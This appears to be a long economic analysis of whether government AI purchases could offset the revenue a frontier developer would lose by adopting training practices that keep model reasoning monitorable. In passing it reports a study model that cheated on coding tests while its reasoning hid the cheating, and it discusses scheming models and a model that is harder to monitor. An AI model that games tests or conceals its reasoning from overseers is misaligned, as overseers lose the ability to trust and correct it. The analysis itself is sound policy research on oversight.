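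The government share is so small that only an enormous slump in commercial sales would make governments important customers. If Anthropic's and OpenAI's commercial sales halved and government payments didn't change, the share would rise only from 1.1% to 2.1%. Commercial sales would have to fall by about 90% for it to reach 10%. Government payments could easily fall in a slump too, because agencies buy on terms with no minimum spend.

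Governments could still have more influence in a slump than these percentages suggest. Anthropic owes hundreds of billions of dollars for computing whether or not customers use it, so in a bad year it would be reluctant to lose even a small, reliable source of revenue.

### What could lower the share

If the government share falls further, the most likely reason is that commercial sales will have kept growing faster than government sales. Companies can add agents as soon as they find a profitable use for them, while agencies must first get security approval and fit the bills into budgets that legislators set.

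Lower prices could have a similar effect. Rolfes told Morningstar that in July the average price of AI text fell by 13.6% at Vercel, a company that helps developers build websites and gives them access to Claude. Customers used 59% more of it, so spending rose by 37%. Governments might not increase their use as much. An agency that uses AI mainly to draft and summarise documents has a limited number of them, and could treat a price cut as a saving. If commercial spending rose by 37% while agencies used the same amount at prices 13.6% lower, the government share would fall from 1.1% to 0.7%. The share would likely fall by less than this, because Vercel's customers are software developers, who probably increase their use more readily than most companies do.

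An OpenAI spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that the company's advertising business was "scaling rapidly" and that it saw commercial opportunities in areas such as cybersecurity. Growth in advertising lowers the government share, because government agencies buy few adverts in chatbots. Cybersecurity might raise it, because governments are among the largest buyers.

Governments could also buy less from American developers. European countries want domestic suppliers, and agencies anywhere could run models with freely downloadable weights on their own machines. Political disputes are another risk. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that selling to government agencies exposes it to changes in the government's view of the company or its technology, Business Standard reports. A developer that expects officials to change their minds every few years will value a promise to keep buying in return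 for costlier training at less than the contract's face value.

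## How a weaker model loses revenue

Governments supply about 1% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue, so whether they could pay for costlier training depends on how much of the other 99% the companies would lose by selling a weaker model. A developer whose models fell one month behind would probably lose about 2% of its commercial revenue, with a plausible range of 0% to 7%. The estimated loss is 8% (2% to 20%) at three months behind and 25% (8% to 50%) at six. The ranges are wide because researchers have measured how much the training practices weaken a model mostly in fairly small models, and no good published estimate exists of how much spending customers move when quality drops.

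### What the practices cost in tests

Training a model to make its reasoning easy to follow can lower its accuracy by a few percentage points. Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, using Qwen3-14B and Phi4-reasoning-plus, two small models that anyone can download. Each model wrote out its reasoning, and the researchers cut the text off a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. They gave the fragments to a panel of three models and rewarded the original model when the panel reached the same answer. On four sets of logic and reasoning problems, this reward alone cut accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points in Qwen3 and 2.2 points in Phi4.

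The researchers removed the loss by adding a second kind of training, which taught the model correct answers without touching its reasoning. Qwen3 finished 1.8 points more accurate than it started, and Phi4 1.5 points. Training purely for accuracy on the same problems raised both models by about 3 points, so making the reasoning readable still reduced the gain by about 1 point in Qwen3 and 1.5 points in Phi4. One of the four test sets has only 120 questions, so a single answer changes its score by 0.8 points, and differences this small could be noise.

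Other practices require more computing power rather than reduce accuracy. Bakker and Anwar took GPT-OSS-120B, a downloadable OpenAI model, and trained it to reason more briefly, as developers do to save money. On graduate-level science questions, its reasoning shrank from an average of 71 sentences to 24. Its score for complete and legible reasoning, assigned by an AI judge, fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. A developer that refused to shorten its models' reasoning would pay for about three times as much reasoning text on questions like these, for a fairly modest gain in readability.

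Restoring only part of the lost readability gave up much less of the savings. On the science questions, Bakker and Anwar's reward for informative reasoning recovered 56% of the lost readability and gave up 20% of the savings. On competition mathematics, it recovered 24% and gave up 27%. The repaired model's task scores held steady. When they applied the same reward to a model not first trained to be brief, its reasoning became 14% or 62% longer, depending on how freely they let its behaviour change.

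OpenAI's "monitorability tax" is the extra computing needed to replace a large model with a smaller one that reasons at length. To study it, OpenAI trained a family of models whose initial training used amounts of computing that differed by a factor of up to a hundred, and compared them at equal scores on science, mathematics and programming problems. OpenAI found that the swap also loses a little capability, but it didn't reduce either the extra computing or the lost capability to a single number. It trained each model only once, and it left out the extra time customers would have to wait. It also tested a cheaper option, asking the model follow-up questions about what it did and reading the reasoning behind its replies. A developer needs to do this only when something looks suspicious.

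Overseers also need the reasoning to be in a language they know. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025) reports that even leading reasoning models often fail to think in the language a user asks for. Stricter prompts and further training on 100 to 250 examples both made them comply more often, but accuracy fell markedly. By contrast, *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) found that forcing models to reason in Latin or Chinese script improved accuracy. Both results make sense if models lose ability only when they have to reason outside their strongest languages. In that case, a government that required reasoning in English would get a model almost as capable, while one that required Estonian might get a much weaker one.

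Teaching reasoning models to refuse dangerous requests can also weaken their reasoning. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports lower reasoning scores on three benchmarks after such training, and the method that made models safest also lowered accuracy the most. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as how far a model's reasoning score falls below its score before safety training, and proposes a set of rewards meant to avoid this drop. Refusing dangerous requests is a different problem from scheming, so these results are only indirect evidence about scheming.

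| Practice | Tested on | Measured cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward reasoning that other models can follow | Two 14-billion-parameter models | 2.2 to 3.2 points of accuracy | Sivakumaran and colleagues |
| The same, with extra training on answers | The same models | 1 to 1.5 points, compared with training purely for accuracy | Sivakumaran and colleagues |
| Don't reward brevity | GPT-OSS-120B | About three times as much reasoning text | Bakker and Anwar |
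| Reward informative reasoning | GPT-OSS-120B | 14% to 62% more reasoning text | Bakker and Anwar |
| Use a smaller model that reasons longer | A family of OpenAI test models | More computing per answer and a slight loss of capability | OpenAI |

The practices that would probably cost the most are missing from the table. There seems to be no published measurement of what a frontier developer loses by never grading its models' reasoning, by avoiding looped designs like the one in Astra, or by cutting back on training that rewards only the outcome of long tasks. OpenAI has shown that some architectural changes improve a model's unwritten reasoning, but not how much a developer would lose without them. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) asks every frontier developer to publish how its models' unwritten reasoning changes as they get better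 at predicting text. Those figures would show how much each improvement reduces monitorability, which is part of what a buyer would need to know.

### Turning a penalty into months

Customers compare a model with its rivals, and the rivals keep improving, so the most useful unit for a capability penalty is time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year:

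365 days ÷ 14 points ≈ 26 days per point

A model one month behind is therefore about 1.2 points weaker than it would have been, a model three months behind is about 3.5 points weaker, and a model six months behind is 7 points weaker. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, also from Epoch AI, uses a different method and gives a similar pace. It equates a year of progress at the frontier with the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, which is about 12 points on the index.

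In the same work, Epoch AI estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of about six each year. If a practice multiplies the computing needed to train an equally good model by *k*, it therefore delays the developer by 12 × ln(*k*) ÷ ln(6) months.

| Extra training computing | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 months |
| 50% | 2.7 months |
| Twice as much | 4.6 months |
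| Three times as much | 7.4 months |

This applies only to computing used in training. Longer reasoning raises the cost of each answer, so it works more like a price increase.

The conversion from points to months has at least two weaknesses. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5, which set the record in June 2026, a score of 162.5 with a 90% range of 159.3 to 165.8. That range is about three points, or two and a half months, either way, so the index can't reliably detect a penalty of one month. Accuracy points on a single test also aren't index points, so the 3.2 points that Qwen3 lost can't simply be converted at 26 days per point.

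The pace of progress also changes. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts it at about 8 points a year before April 2024, or 46 days per point, and 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI's newsletter reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, which is 11.5 points above the record set five months earlier, in June, or about 13 days per point. If that speed lasts, a practice that lowers a model's score by a fixed number of points will put a developer about half as far behind in time as it would at 15 points a year, but each month of delay will put the developer about twice as many points behind.

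The index also gives a very rough upper limit on how far limiting outcome-based training could set a developer back. In February 2025, the best model without reasoning training was GPT-4.5, at 137.6, and the best with it was o1, at 142.7. That 5-point gap equaled about four months of frontier progress. Models without reasoning training were improving by only 6 points a year, so if both trends had continued, the gap would now be about 19 points, or 16 months. A developer that only trimmed its training on long tasks would fall behind by far less, but how much less is unknown.

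### What customers do when a better model appears

The best public evidence on how customers choose models comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models through one connection. Switching there is about as easy as it can be. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) draws on daily usage figures for 249 models from January to April 2025 to examine what happened around three model releases.

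Usage of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro jumped after release and settled within a few weeks, but whether rivals lost usage is much less clear. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, usage of its predecessor, Claude 3.5, plainly fell, but usage of DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama didn't visibly move. The two Gemini models seemed to bring in new usage without taking any from competitors. Programming tools and chat apps also used several models at once, so many of them can add a better model without dropping the old one.

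Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the closest example in this data of a weaker model keeping its customers. Gemini 2.5 Pro came out a month later, scored 72.9% on a coding benchmark to Claude's 60.4%, and cost $1.25 per million tokens (pieces of words) to Claude's $3. On Epoch AI's index, Claude was about two and a half months behind. Yet Claude remained the most popular model in both of the coding tools Fradkin examined. He suggests that it may have been better in ways benchmarks miss or fitted better with particular tools, or that its users may have liked the brand.

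This evidence is weaker than it looks. Fradkin's data stop about two weeks after Gemini 2.5 Pro arrived, and the available version was free but had usage limits. OpenRouter's users are mainly programmers and people who chat with fictional characters. Fradkin describes usage but doesn't estimate how demand responds to price or quality, and calls the response to price the most obvious open question.

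Some customers stay with a model because switching takes work. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that customers of hosted open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, kept using older versions alongside newer ones. A company that has tested a model on its own tasks, adjusted its prompts and set its budget has reason not to switch. The data are a snapshot, so they can't show how quickly customers eventually move.

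Anthropic's second quarter of 2026 is a larger and more recent example. Its revenue grew by about 144%, while OpenAI's grew by 18%. OpenAI had the stronger model for almost the whole quarter, according to Epoch AI's index.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's best score | Anthropic's best score | Anthropic's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April | 158.6 | 155.0 | 3.1 months |
| 1 May | 161.7 | 155.9 | 5.0 months |
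| 1 June | 161.7 | 157.7 | 3.4 months |

OpenAI's scores in the table are for its "Pro" models, which presumably cost more and had fewer users. Without them, Anthropic was about one to two months behind. It took the lead with Fable 5 on 9 June, but soon had to withdraw the model temporarily because of the government's export restrictions. In April, when it was three or more months behind, Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time, according to figures from the payments company Ramp, cited by Axios.

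Anthropic grew much faster than its main rival, OpenAI, despite lagging by a few months on a general index. Its models may have been better at what companies were buying, mostly coding and long agent tasks. It also sold through several cloud companies, while OpenAI's contract with Microsoft limited its ability to do the same. Anthropic might have grown even faster with a stronger model, but its growth is a good reason to doubt that customers leave in large numbers as soon as a rival's model scores higher.

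Surveys add little evidence. The Bain survey asked companies what AI had saved them, and low savings could push a buyer towards either a better model or a cheaper one. Business buyers who spoke to Axios were mostly worried about price. But Michael Levine, the finance chief of the cryptocurrency company Fireblocks, said that nobody can make a three- or five-year bet on a supplier because a competitor might jump ahead of everyone, which suggests that Fireblocks intends to keep switching.

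### OpenAI's rebound in 2026

OpenAI's revenue growth rose from 18% to nearly 50% in the third quarter. Before that, the company had fallen behind Anthropic by some measures, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the recovery to recent models and products for businesses. If so, customers held back while OpenAI's models were less attractive and came back when the models improved.

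The size of the rebound limits how much revenue the new models could have added. If revenue had grown by another 18%, it would have reached $7.9 billion. OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion, so the new models added at most $2.1 billion, or 21% of the quarter's revenue.

Several other things contributed to that 21%. The company cut its prices aggressively, and customers might have bought more of the old models at those prices too. Sarah Friar, the finance chief, credited the company's research and business products. 杨 reports that she named its coding and cybersecurity products and Dots, a platform for running AI agents inside companies. She also said that sales to small and medium-sized businesses grew more in the third quarter than in the previous six quarters combined, which seems to reflect a new sales effort as much as a better model. Sina Finance's *OpenAI第三季度营收升至100亿美元* (2026) also cites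 demand for image models and rising advertising sales. Advertising probably explains little of the extra growth, because it would show up in consumer revenue, which rose only 20%.

The models had not improved much. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three versions OpenAI released on 9 July, scored 161.1 on the index, slightly below April's GPT-5.5 Pro. It scored 2.4 points higher than the ordinary GPT-5.5, a gain equal to about two months of progress. The weakest version, Luna, matched the best model of early February and was presumably much cheaper to run. OpenAI did not release Astra, a bigger improvement, until later in the quarter. Much of the improvement customers saw in July was therefore probably in value for money.

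If capability explains between a quarter and a half of the extra growth, a gain of roughly two or three months was worth 5% to 10% of OpenAI's revenue. That is a guess, but it is about the only estimate available that is based on a frontier developer's actual sales. A reason for caution is that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about the same at the end of November as at the end of September, although customers could buy Astra throughout.

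### Cheaper models and more trustworthy ones

Many customers don't need the best model. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a study of OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Closed models, which only their developers and licensed partners can run, handled about 80% of the text in that period, and open-weight models achieved about 90% of their performance. The paper says closed models cost about six times as much, though the two average prices it quotes, $1.86 and $0.23 per million tokens, differ by a factor of eight. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading American developers handled 23% of the text on OpenRouter.

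The loss of revenue was smaller than the loss of text, because closed models charge so much more. Suppose that closed models still cost six times as much and that everything else on the platform sells at open-weight prices. Then the closed models' share of spending fell from 96% to 64%:

0.80 × 6 ÷ (0.80 × 6 + 0.20) = 96%

0.23 × 6 ÷ (0.23 × 6 + 0.77) = 64%

The second share leaves out closed models from smaller developers, so the true fall was probably less steep. The American developers' usage also kept rising in absolute terms, because the whole platform was growing.

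Open-weight models won this business by becoming more capable at a low price, even though they hadn't caught up with the best closed models. In August 2025 the best open-weight model was about 5 points behind GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, and in July 2026 Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about 5 points behind the leader, Claude Fable 5. But an open-weight model of 2026 is better than any closed model of 2025, which is presumably enough for a lot of ordinary work. Matt Rogers, who runs the food-waste company Mill, told Axios that the risk of companies moving to cheaper models was "existential".

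If much of the market cares more about price than capability, a developer that adopted costlier training and sold a slightly weaker model at the same price might lose few of those customers. But practices that lengthen reasoning raise the price, which is what these customers object to. At Vercel, usage rose sharply in July as prices fell, which suggests that demand there responded strongly to price, though some of that growth would have happened anyway.

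The 5-point gap also marks a threshold. It is worth about four and a half months. A frontier developer that took a three-month penalty would still be ahead of the best open-weight models, but not by much, and one that took a six-month penalty would be charging several times as much for a weaker product. (Fable 5.2's jump in November may have widened the gap, at least until the next strong open-weight release.)

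A developer might recover some of the loss by selling a more trustworthy model, which some buyers would value. Sivakumaran and colleagues point to medicine, law and scientific research, where people need a faithful explanation as well as an answer. Some of the training might also improve the product. Bakker and Anwar started with a small model that passed the coding tests it could see mostly by cheating, and its reasoning hid the cheating. After their training, the share of its programs that worked properly rose from 11% to 49%. A company that runs agents on its own software would pay for that, but the researchers had deliberately made the model cheat, so an ordinary commercial model has less to gain.

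The only real test so far counts against the idea that customers will pay more for trustworthy models. Sina Finance lists Astra among the models that drove up OpenAI's API sales, even though OpenAI had disclosed that the model was harder to monitor. Customers who cared about monitorability may have stayed away unnoticed, but they were too few to stop sales from rising that quarter. Any premium for trustworthy models is probably small outside a few regulated industries, and the estimates below leave it out.

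### Estimated losses

These estimates describe a single developer that stays a fixed distance behind where it would otherwise have been, for a year or more, while its rivals carry on as before. Each estimate gives the loss as a share of the commercial revenue the developer would have earned without the penalty.

Treating a weaker model as a delay gives an upper estimate of the lost revenue. If revenue depended only on how good a model was, a developer one month behind would earn what it would have earned a month earlier. By Sacra's estimate, Anthropic's run rate grew by about 23% between July and October, or 7% a month. At that rate, a one-month delay would cost 7% of revenue, three months 19% and six months 34%. These figures are probably too high, because much of a developer's growth comes from customers finding new uses for models they already have. For OpenAI, whose revenue has hardly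 grown since September, the same method gives a loss of about zero.

| Capability penalty | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0% | 2% | 7% |
| Three months | 2% | 8% | 20% |
| Six months | 8% | 25% | 50% |

The low column is based on Anthropic's experience in the spring and on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which both suggest that customers tolerate a lag of a few months if they like the product. The high column uses the delay method for one and three months, and its three-month figure is also close to all of OpenAI's extra growth in the summer. Its six-month figure is well above 34%, because open-weight models would be ahead by then.

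The middle column comes from separate guesses for two groups of customers. The estimate assumes that companies paying by usage cut their spending by 2.5%, 10% and 30%. The 30% figure is similar to the fall in closed models' share of spending on OpenRouter. Subscribers are less likely to notice a small difference, so the estimate assumes losses of 1%, 4% and 12%. Anthropic earns about 80% of its revenue from usage. OpenAI earns about half of its revenue from businesses, and the estimate treats all of them as paying by usage.

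| Capability penalty | Anthropic's yearly loss | OpenAI's yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| One month | $1.5 billion (2.2%) | $0.7 billion (1.8%) |
| Three months | $6.0 billion (8.8%) | $2.8 billion (7.0%) |
| Six months | $18 billion (26%) | $8.4 billion (21%) |

The dollar figures are each company's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four, and they will grow with its sales. The one-month row has the largest relative uncertainty, because a penalty that small is hard to detect even with good tests. A developer might lose nothing, or it might lose a few very large customers who run their own comparisons. Anthropic's five largest customers supply a quarter of its revenue.

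Each developer would lose less revenue if all the leading ones accepted the same penalty, but it would still lose some. Fradkin found that new models often bring in new spending rather than taking it from rivals, and weaker models across the industry would bring in less new spending. Open-weight developers, which would not have accepted the penalty, would also be closer behind. In that case, losses of perhaps half those in the tables seem reasonable, though there is even less evidence for this estimate than for the others.

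## How large a capability penalty government purchases could offset

Current government spending could probably compensate Anthropic for falling about 11 days behind where it would otherwise be, and OpenAI for just under four weeks. Nobody knows well how customers react to a weaker model, so the true figure for either company could be a few days or a couple of months. Offsetting a three-month lag at both companies would take about $9 billion a year in government purchases, or about $4 billion in direct payments.

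### The break-even condition

Suppose governments will buy only from developers that adopt a costly training practice for all their frontier models. Whether adopting the practice pays depends on:

- *R*, the developer's total yearly revenue
- *g*, the share of that revenue that comes from governments
- *m_g* and *m_o*, the gross margins on government sales and on other sales, meaning the part of each dollar left after the direct cost of serving the customer
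- *L*, the fraction of its other revenue that the developer loses because its model is weaker
- *K*, any extra yearly cost of the practice, such as more computing.

A developer that refuses loses its government customers and keeps everyone else. Its yearly gross profit is:

m_o × (1 − g) × R

A developer that adopts the practice keeps its government customers, loses some of the others and pays the extra cost:

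m_g × g × R + m_o × (1 − L) × (1 − g) × R − K

Adopting pays if the second amount is at least as large as the first. The profit on customers who stay either way appears in both, so it cancels out:

g × m_g × R ≥ L × (1 − g) × m_o × R + K

The left side is the profit on government sales. The right side is the profit lost on other sales, plus the extra cost. If both margins are the same and the practice costs nothing extra to run, the margins and total revenue cancel too:

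L ≤ g ÷ (1 − g)

The right side is now the break-even loss, the largest fraction of its other revenue that a developer could lose and still break even. It is 0.7% for a government share of 0.7%, 5.3% for a share of 5%, and 25% for a share of 20%. It rises faster than the share because a developer with a larger government share has less other revenue to lose.

Anthropic gets roughly $550 million a year from governments and $67.4 billion from everyone else, so the government money would offset losing 0.8% of its other revenue. OpenAI's $590 million from governments would offset losing 1.5% of its other revenue.

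### How far behind a developer could afford to fall

In the middle estimate, a developer loses 2% of its commercial revenue if it is one month behind, 8% if it is three months behind and 25% if it is six months behind. The table uses the low, middle and high estimates to convert each break-even loss into months behind, assuming that losses rise in a straight line between these delays.

| Government share | Break-even loss | Affordable delay if customers leave readily | Middle estimate | If customers are loyal |
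|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 0.7% | 3 days | 11 days | 1.7 months |
| 1.5% | 1.5% | 7 days | 23 days | 2.5 months |
| 5% | 5.3% | 23 days | 2.1 months | 4.6 months |
| 10% | 11.1% | 1.6 months | 3.5 months | More than 6 months |
| 20% | 25% | 3.5 months | 6 months | More than 6 months |

By Epoch AI's estimate of how quickly training becomes more efficient, an 11-day delay corresponds to a practice that raises the computing needed for training by about 5%. That leaves little room for any practice that adds noticeably to the computing needed.

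The last column is the best case for the purchasing idea. Benchmarks can't reliably detect a one-month gap, and if customers can't either, a small capability penalty costs the developer nothing. Even a tiny government contract would then be enough to persuade the developer to accept the penalty. But a developer that expected to lose nothing would need little persuading anyway, so the purchasing condition would mostly speed up a change that was already cheap.

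The amount at stake is also small compared with Anthropic's recent growth. Its revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026, or about 0.42% a day if growth was steady. At that rate, revenue grows by 0.7% in less than two days. At the slower pace of July to October, it takes about three days. OpenAI has grown so little since September that 1.5% of its revenue equals about six weeks of growth, which is one reason it might care more about government customers than Anthropic does.

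A weaker model could also slow a company's growth, and then the loss would compound. If Anthropic would otherwise keep growing by 47% a quarter, and a capability penalty cut that to 46%, its revenue after a year would be 2.7% lower. That is more than three times the government's share of its revenue. The break-even loss is calculated as a fixed fraction of revenue, without compounding, so it is probably too high for a company growing this fast.

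### Gross margins and half-price sales

The simple formula assumes that a dollar of revenue from an agency is as profitable as a dollar from a company. That is unlikely, because federal agencies now get 50% off OpenAI's list prices and 40% off Anthropic's.

Anthropic projected that it would spend 56 cents on computing for each dollar of second-quarter revenue, according to Rolfes, who took this to imply a gross margin of about 44%. If serving a customer costs 56% of the list price, a developer that sells to an agency at half price would lose 6 cents per dollar of list price, so it would have no profit from that business to protect.

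The 56 cents almost certainly overstates serving costs. According to Sacra, the prospectus later showed that Anthropic's revenue was 2.08 times its spending on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter and 1.72 times in the third, so that spending came to about 48 and then 58 cents per dollar of revenue. Lorica (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO* that these figures include the cost of training new models. Anthropic pays for training whether or not an agency uses the resulting model, so training doesn't belong in the cost of a government sale.

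Outsiders can't separate Anthropic's training costs from its serving costs, because its filing gives neither the amount of text it processes nor its cost per token (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026, *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*). *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* (Palazzolo) hints that serving costs are far lower than total computing costs. An 85% margin can't include training, because all computing together took about half of revenue.

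The next table tries several serving costs, treating every government as if it got the American discounts.

| Cost of serving, as a share of list price | Margin at full price | Margin at 40% off | Margin at half price | Anthropic's break-even loss | OpenAI's break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 85% | 75% | 70% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 70% | 50% | 40% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| 48% | 52% | 20% | 4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
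| 58% | 42% | 3% | −16% | 0.1% | None |

A serving cost of 30% of list price is a reasonable middle guess, since it assumes that about half of Anthropic's third-quarter computing bill went on serving customers. At 30%, the discounts reduce Anthropic's break-even loss by more than a quarter and OpenAI's by over 40%. Both losses were small before the discounts, so the discounts matter much less than the government's share of revenue, unless serving costs are close to half of list price.

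Rolfes also guesses that margins are 15% to 25% on companies that use the API heavily and more than 60% on subscribers who seldom use their subscription. Agencies used to resemble those subscribers, but they now pay by usage. An official who rarely opens ChatGPT therefore brings in almost nothing, and the agencies that do spend money will be the ones running expensive AI agents.

### Empty seats

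Average margins may be the wrong measure over a year or two. Strauss and O'Reilly compare Anthropic to an airline that leases its planes and has to pay for them whether or not the seats are full. Anthropic typically contracts for computing 12 to 18 months ahead. In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) finds that Anthropic can't cancel 70% by value of seven infrastructure deals totaling $630 billion.

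If a developer has idle machines, an extra sale costs almost nothing to serve, so even a half-price government sale is nearly all profit. Losing a commercial customer reduces profit by nearly the full lost revenue, because the developer still pays for the machines that customer was using. Both margins then approach 100%, and the simple break-even loss of g ÷ (1 − g) is about right again.

Anthropic, by contrast, was short of capacity in the third quarter. It spent $5.0 billion, just over half of its computing and infrastructure bill, on short-term computing, which it told investors "currently costs significantly more" than its long-term contracts. When capacity is this scarce, an agency paying 40% less may be using machines that a company would have rented at full price, and the developer might be better off without the agency's business. Losing commercial customers would also hurt Anthropic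 less, because it could give up some of the expensive short-term capacity first.

This could change quickly. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) describes how the company's fixed commitments would squeeze its margins if demand slowed. A developer in that position would want more paying customers, including governments, but it would be even more afraid of losing the customers who provide the other 99% of its revenue.

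### Practices that cost more to run

The extra yearly cost, K, can exceed what a developer earns from governments even if no customer leaves. If serving costs 30% of list price and the discount is 40%, Anthropic earns about $275 million a year in gross profit from governments. It spends around $20 billion a year serving all its customers, so a practice that raised that cost by 1.4% would cancel the benefit. For OpenAI the figure is about 2%.

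When Bakker and Anwar rewarded informative reasoning, the smallest increase they measured in reasoning text was 14%. If half of the serving cost goes to generating reasoning, that would raise the total serving cost by 7%, or $1.4 billion a year for Anthropic, about five times its profit from government sales.

Developers could pass some of this cost on to customers who pay for each token. They charge five or six times as much for tokens a model writes as for tokens it reads, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026). Customers would then pay more for the same work, and many were already complaining about the price of AI in 2026, so passing on the cost would turn a higher K into a higher L.

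Some practices barely raise K. Leaving a model's reasoning out of the grading during reinforcement learning needs no extra machines, and the penalty, if any, would be a weaker model. Practices like this are much better candidates for a purchasing condition than ones that make every answer longer.

### Why developers sell at a discount anyway

Developers compete to offer governments discounts, even though these sales seem to bring in little profit. The simplest explanation is that serving a customer costs much less than half of the list price, so the discounted sales are still profitable. Developers may also offer discounts to win future sales. Anthropic expected its public-sector business to grow to several billion dollars a year, and an agency that builds its systems around one company's model is slow to switch.

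Customers other than the government also buy below cost, though. PitchBook's analysts think the lowest prices on the market don't cover the cost of serving the customer, and that private lenders are funding the difference. In such a market, a discount for agencies is weak evidence that developers value the government more than any other large customer.

Government work could also benefit developers in ways that don't appear as revenue. An endorsement from the Pentagon may reassure banks and hospitals, and officials who use a product every day may be friendlier to the company that makes it. A three-month penalty would cost Anthropic 8.8% of its revenue and OpenAI 7.0%. To offset that loss, each government dollar would need to be worth about 11 commercial dollars to Anthropic, or nearly 5 to OpenAI, with these benefits included. A value of 5 is perhaps imaginable for a company trying to repair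 its reputation after a security incident, but 11 seems too high.

Some of that extra value would come from the government's other powers. Officials can sue, write new rules, or restrict exports, as they did with two of Anthropic's models in June. A developer that complies to stay on good terms with a regulator may care very little about the contract itself.

The formula also assumes that developers care only about profit. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must legally balance its stockholders' returns against the responsible development of AI, so it might accept a loss somewhat larger than the break-even level. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, is sceptical because he thinks the filing plays down the company's willingness to pay real costs for safety.

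### A separate model for governments

A developer could satisfy agencies without risking its other sales by training a separate model for them. The loss on other revenue is then zero, and the condition becomes:

g × m_g × R ≥ K

Anthropic could spend up to about $275 million a year on a government-only model, and OpenAI up to about $235 million. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter, or about $39 billion a year at that pace, so $275 million is 0.7% of the annual cost.

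Whether that is enough depends on how early in training the two models would have to diverge. A rule against grading the reasoning affects only the later stages, so a developer could start from the same pretrained network and run those stages twice. That might fit the budget if the second run were modest. A ban on looped designs like the one in part of OpenAI's Astra affects the network itself, so the developer would have to train a second model from the beginning. It is hard to see how a developer could train and maintain a frontier model for $275 million a year.

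The larger problem with a condition covering only what agencies buy is that everyone else, including the developer's own researchers, would still use the ordinary model. Rijo reports that Anthropic's amended filing warns investors that the company "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. A scheming model helping to build its successors would be much more dangerous than one drafting memos for a federal agency.

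### If rivals comply, or don't

If all the leading developers accepted the same penalty, each might lose about half as much. A one-month penalty would then cost Anthropic about 1.1% of its revenue, slightly more than its break-even loss of 0.8%, and OpenAI about 0.9%, well below its break-even loss of 1.5%. A three-month penalty would cost them 4.4% and 3.5%, more than either company could cover.

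These halved losses are right for a company deciding whether to support an industry-wide rule, but too low for one deciding whether to keep following it. Once its rivals have accepted weaker models, a developer that drops out has the best model on the market and can take their customers, so the incentive to leave is at least as strong as it was before anyone complied. Government money would have to outweigh that entire gain. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a refusal to slow down alone. In his account, the company will accept outside evaluators even if its rivals don't, but wants any other limits to apply across the industry.

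If only one developer complied, it could get all the government business. Governments pay about $1.4 billion a year for frontier models in the middle estimates. If Anthropic received all of it, its break-even loss would rise to 2.0%, enough to offset a delay of about four weeks. In the same position, OpenAI's would rise to 3.5%, enough for about seven weeks. So the first developer to comply could get a better deal than its current government share suggests.

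Governments probably wouldn't buy from only one developer, because they would then depend on a single supplier whose model was weaker than the ones they had just stopped buying. The Pentagon instead added suppliers to GenAI.mil, which started with Gemini and later included ChatGPT and Grok.

### Adding more governments

A developer loses more by refusing a condition when more governments apply it. The next table adds governments in a plausible order. As before, it assumes that half of the spending from governments other than the US federal government goes to OpenAI and 30% to Anthropic. It also goes back to assuming equal margins.

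| Governments applying the condition | Anthropic's break-even loss | Affordable delay | OpenAI's break-even loss | Affordable delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | 0.5% | 7 days | 0.6% | 11 days |
| Plus Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea | 0.6% | 8 days | 0.8% | 15 days |
| Plus US states and cities | 0.7% | 10 days | 1.2% | 21 days |
| Plus the EU and the Gulf states | 0.8% | 11 days | 1.5% | 26 days |

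Persuading every government in the table to join would more than double OpenAI's incentive but increase Anthropic's by only about half. The diplomacy would be slow, and Anthropic's added incentive would offset just four days of delay. Even by 2030, when governments may supply between 1% and 2.5% of the two companies' revenue, all of these governments together could offset a delay of only two to five weeks at the middle estimates.

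A condition that also covered government contractors would put far more revenue at risk. The Pentagon tried something similar against Anthropic in 2026.

### Governments want the strongest model too

All these figures assume that governments would stop buying from a developer that refused their conditions, but agencies have their own reasons to want the strongest model. In its September announcement, as Will quotes it, OpenAI promised public servants "best-in-class tools, including GPT-6 Astra". OpenAI itself said Astra was substantially harder to monitor than its predecessors. The US government is buying, at half price, a model that a condition on readable reasoning might well exclude.

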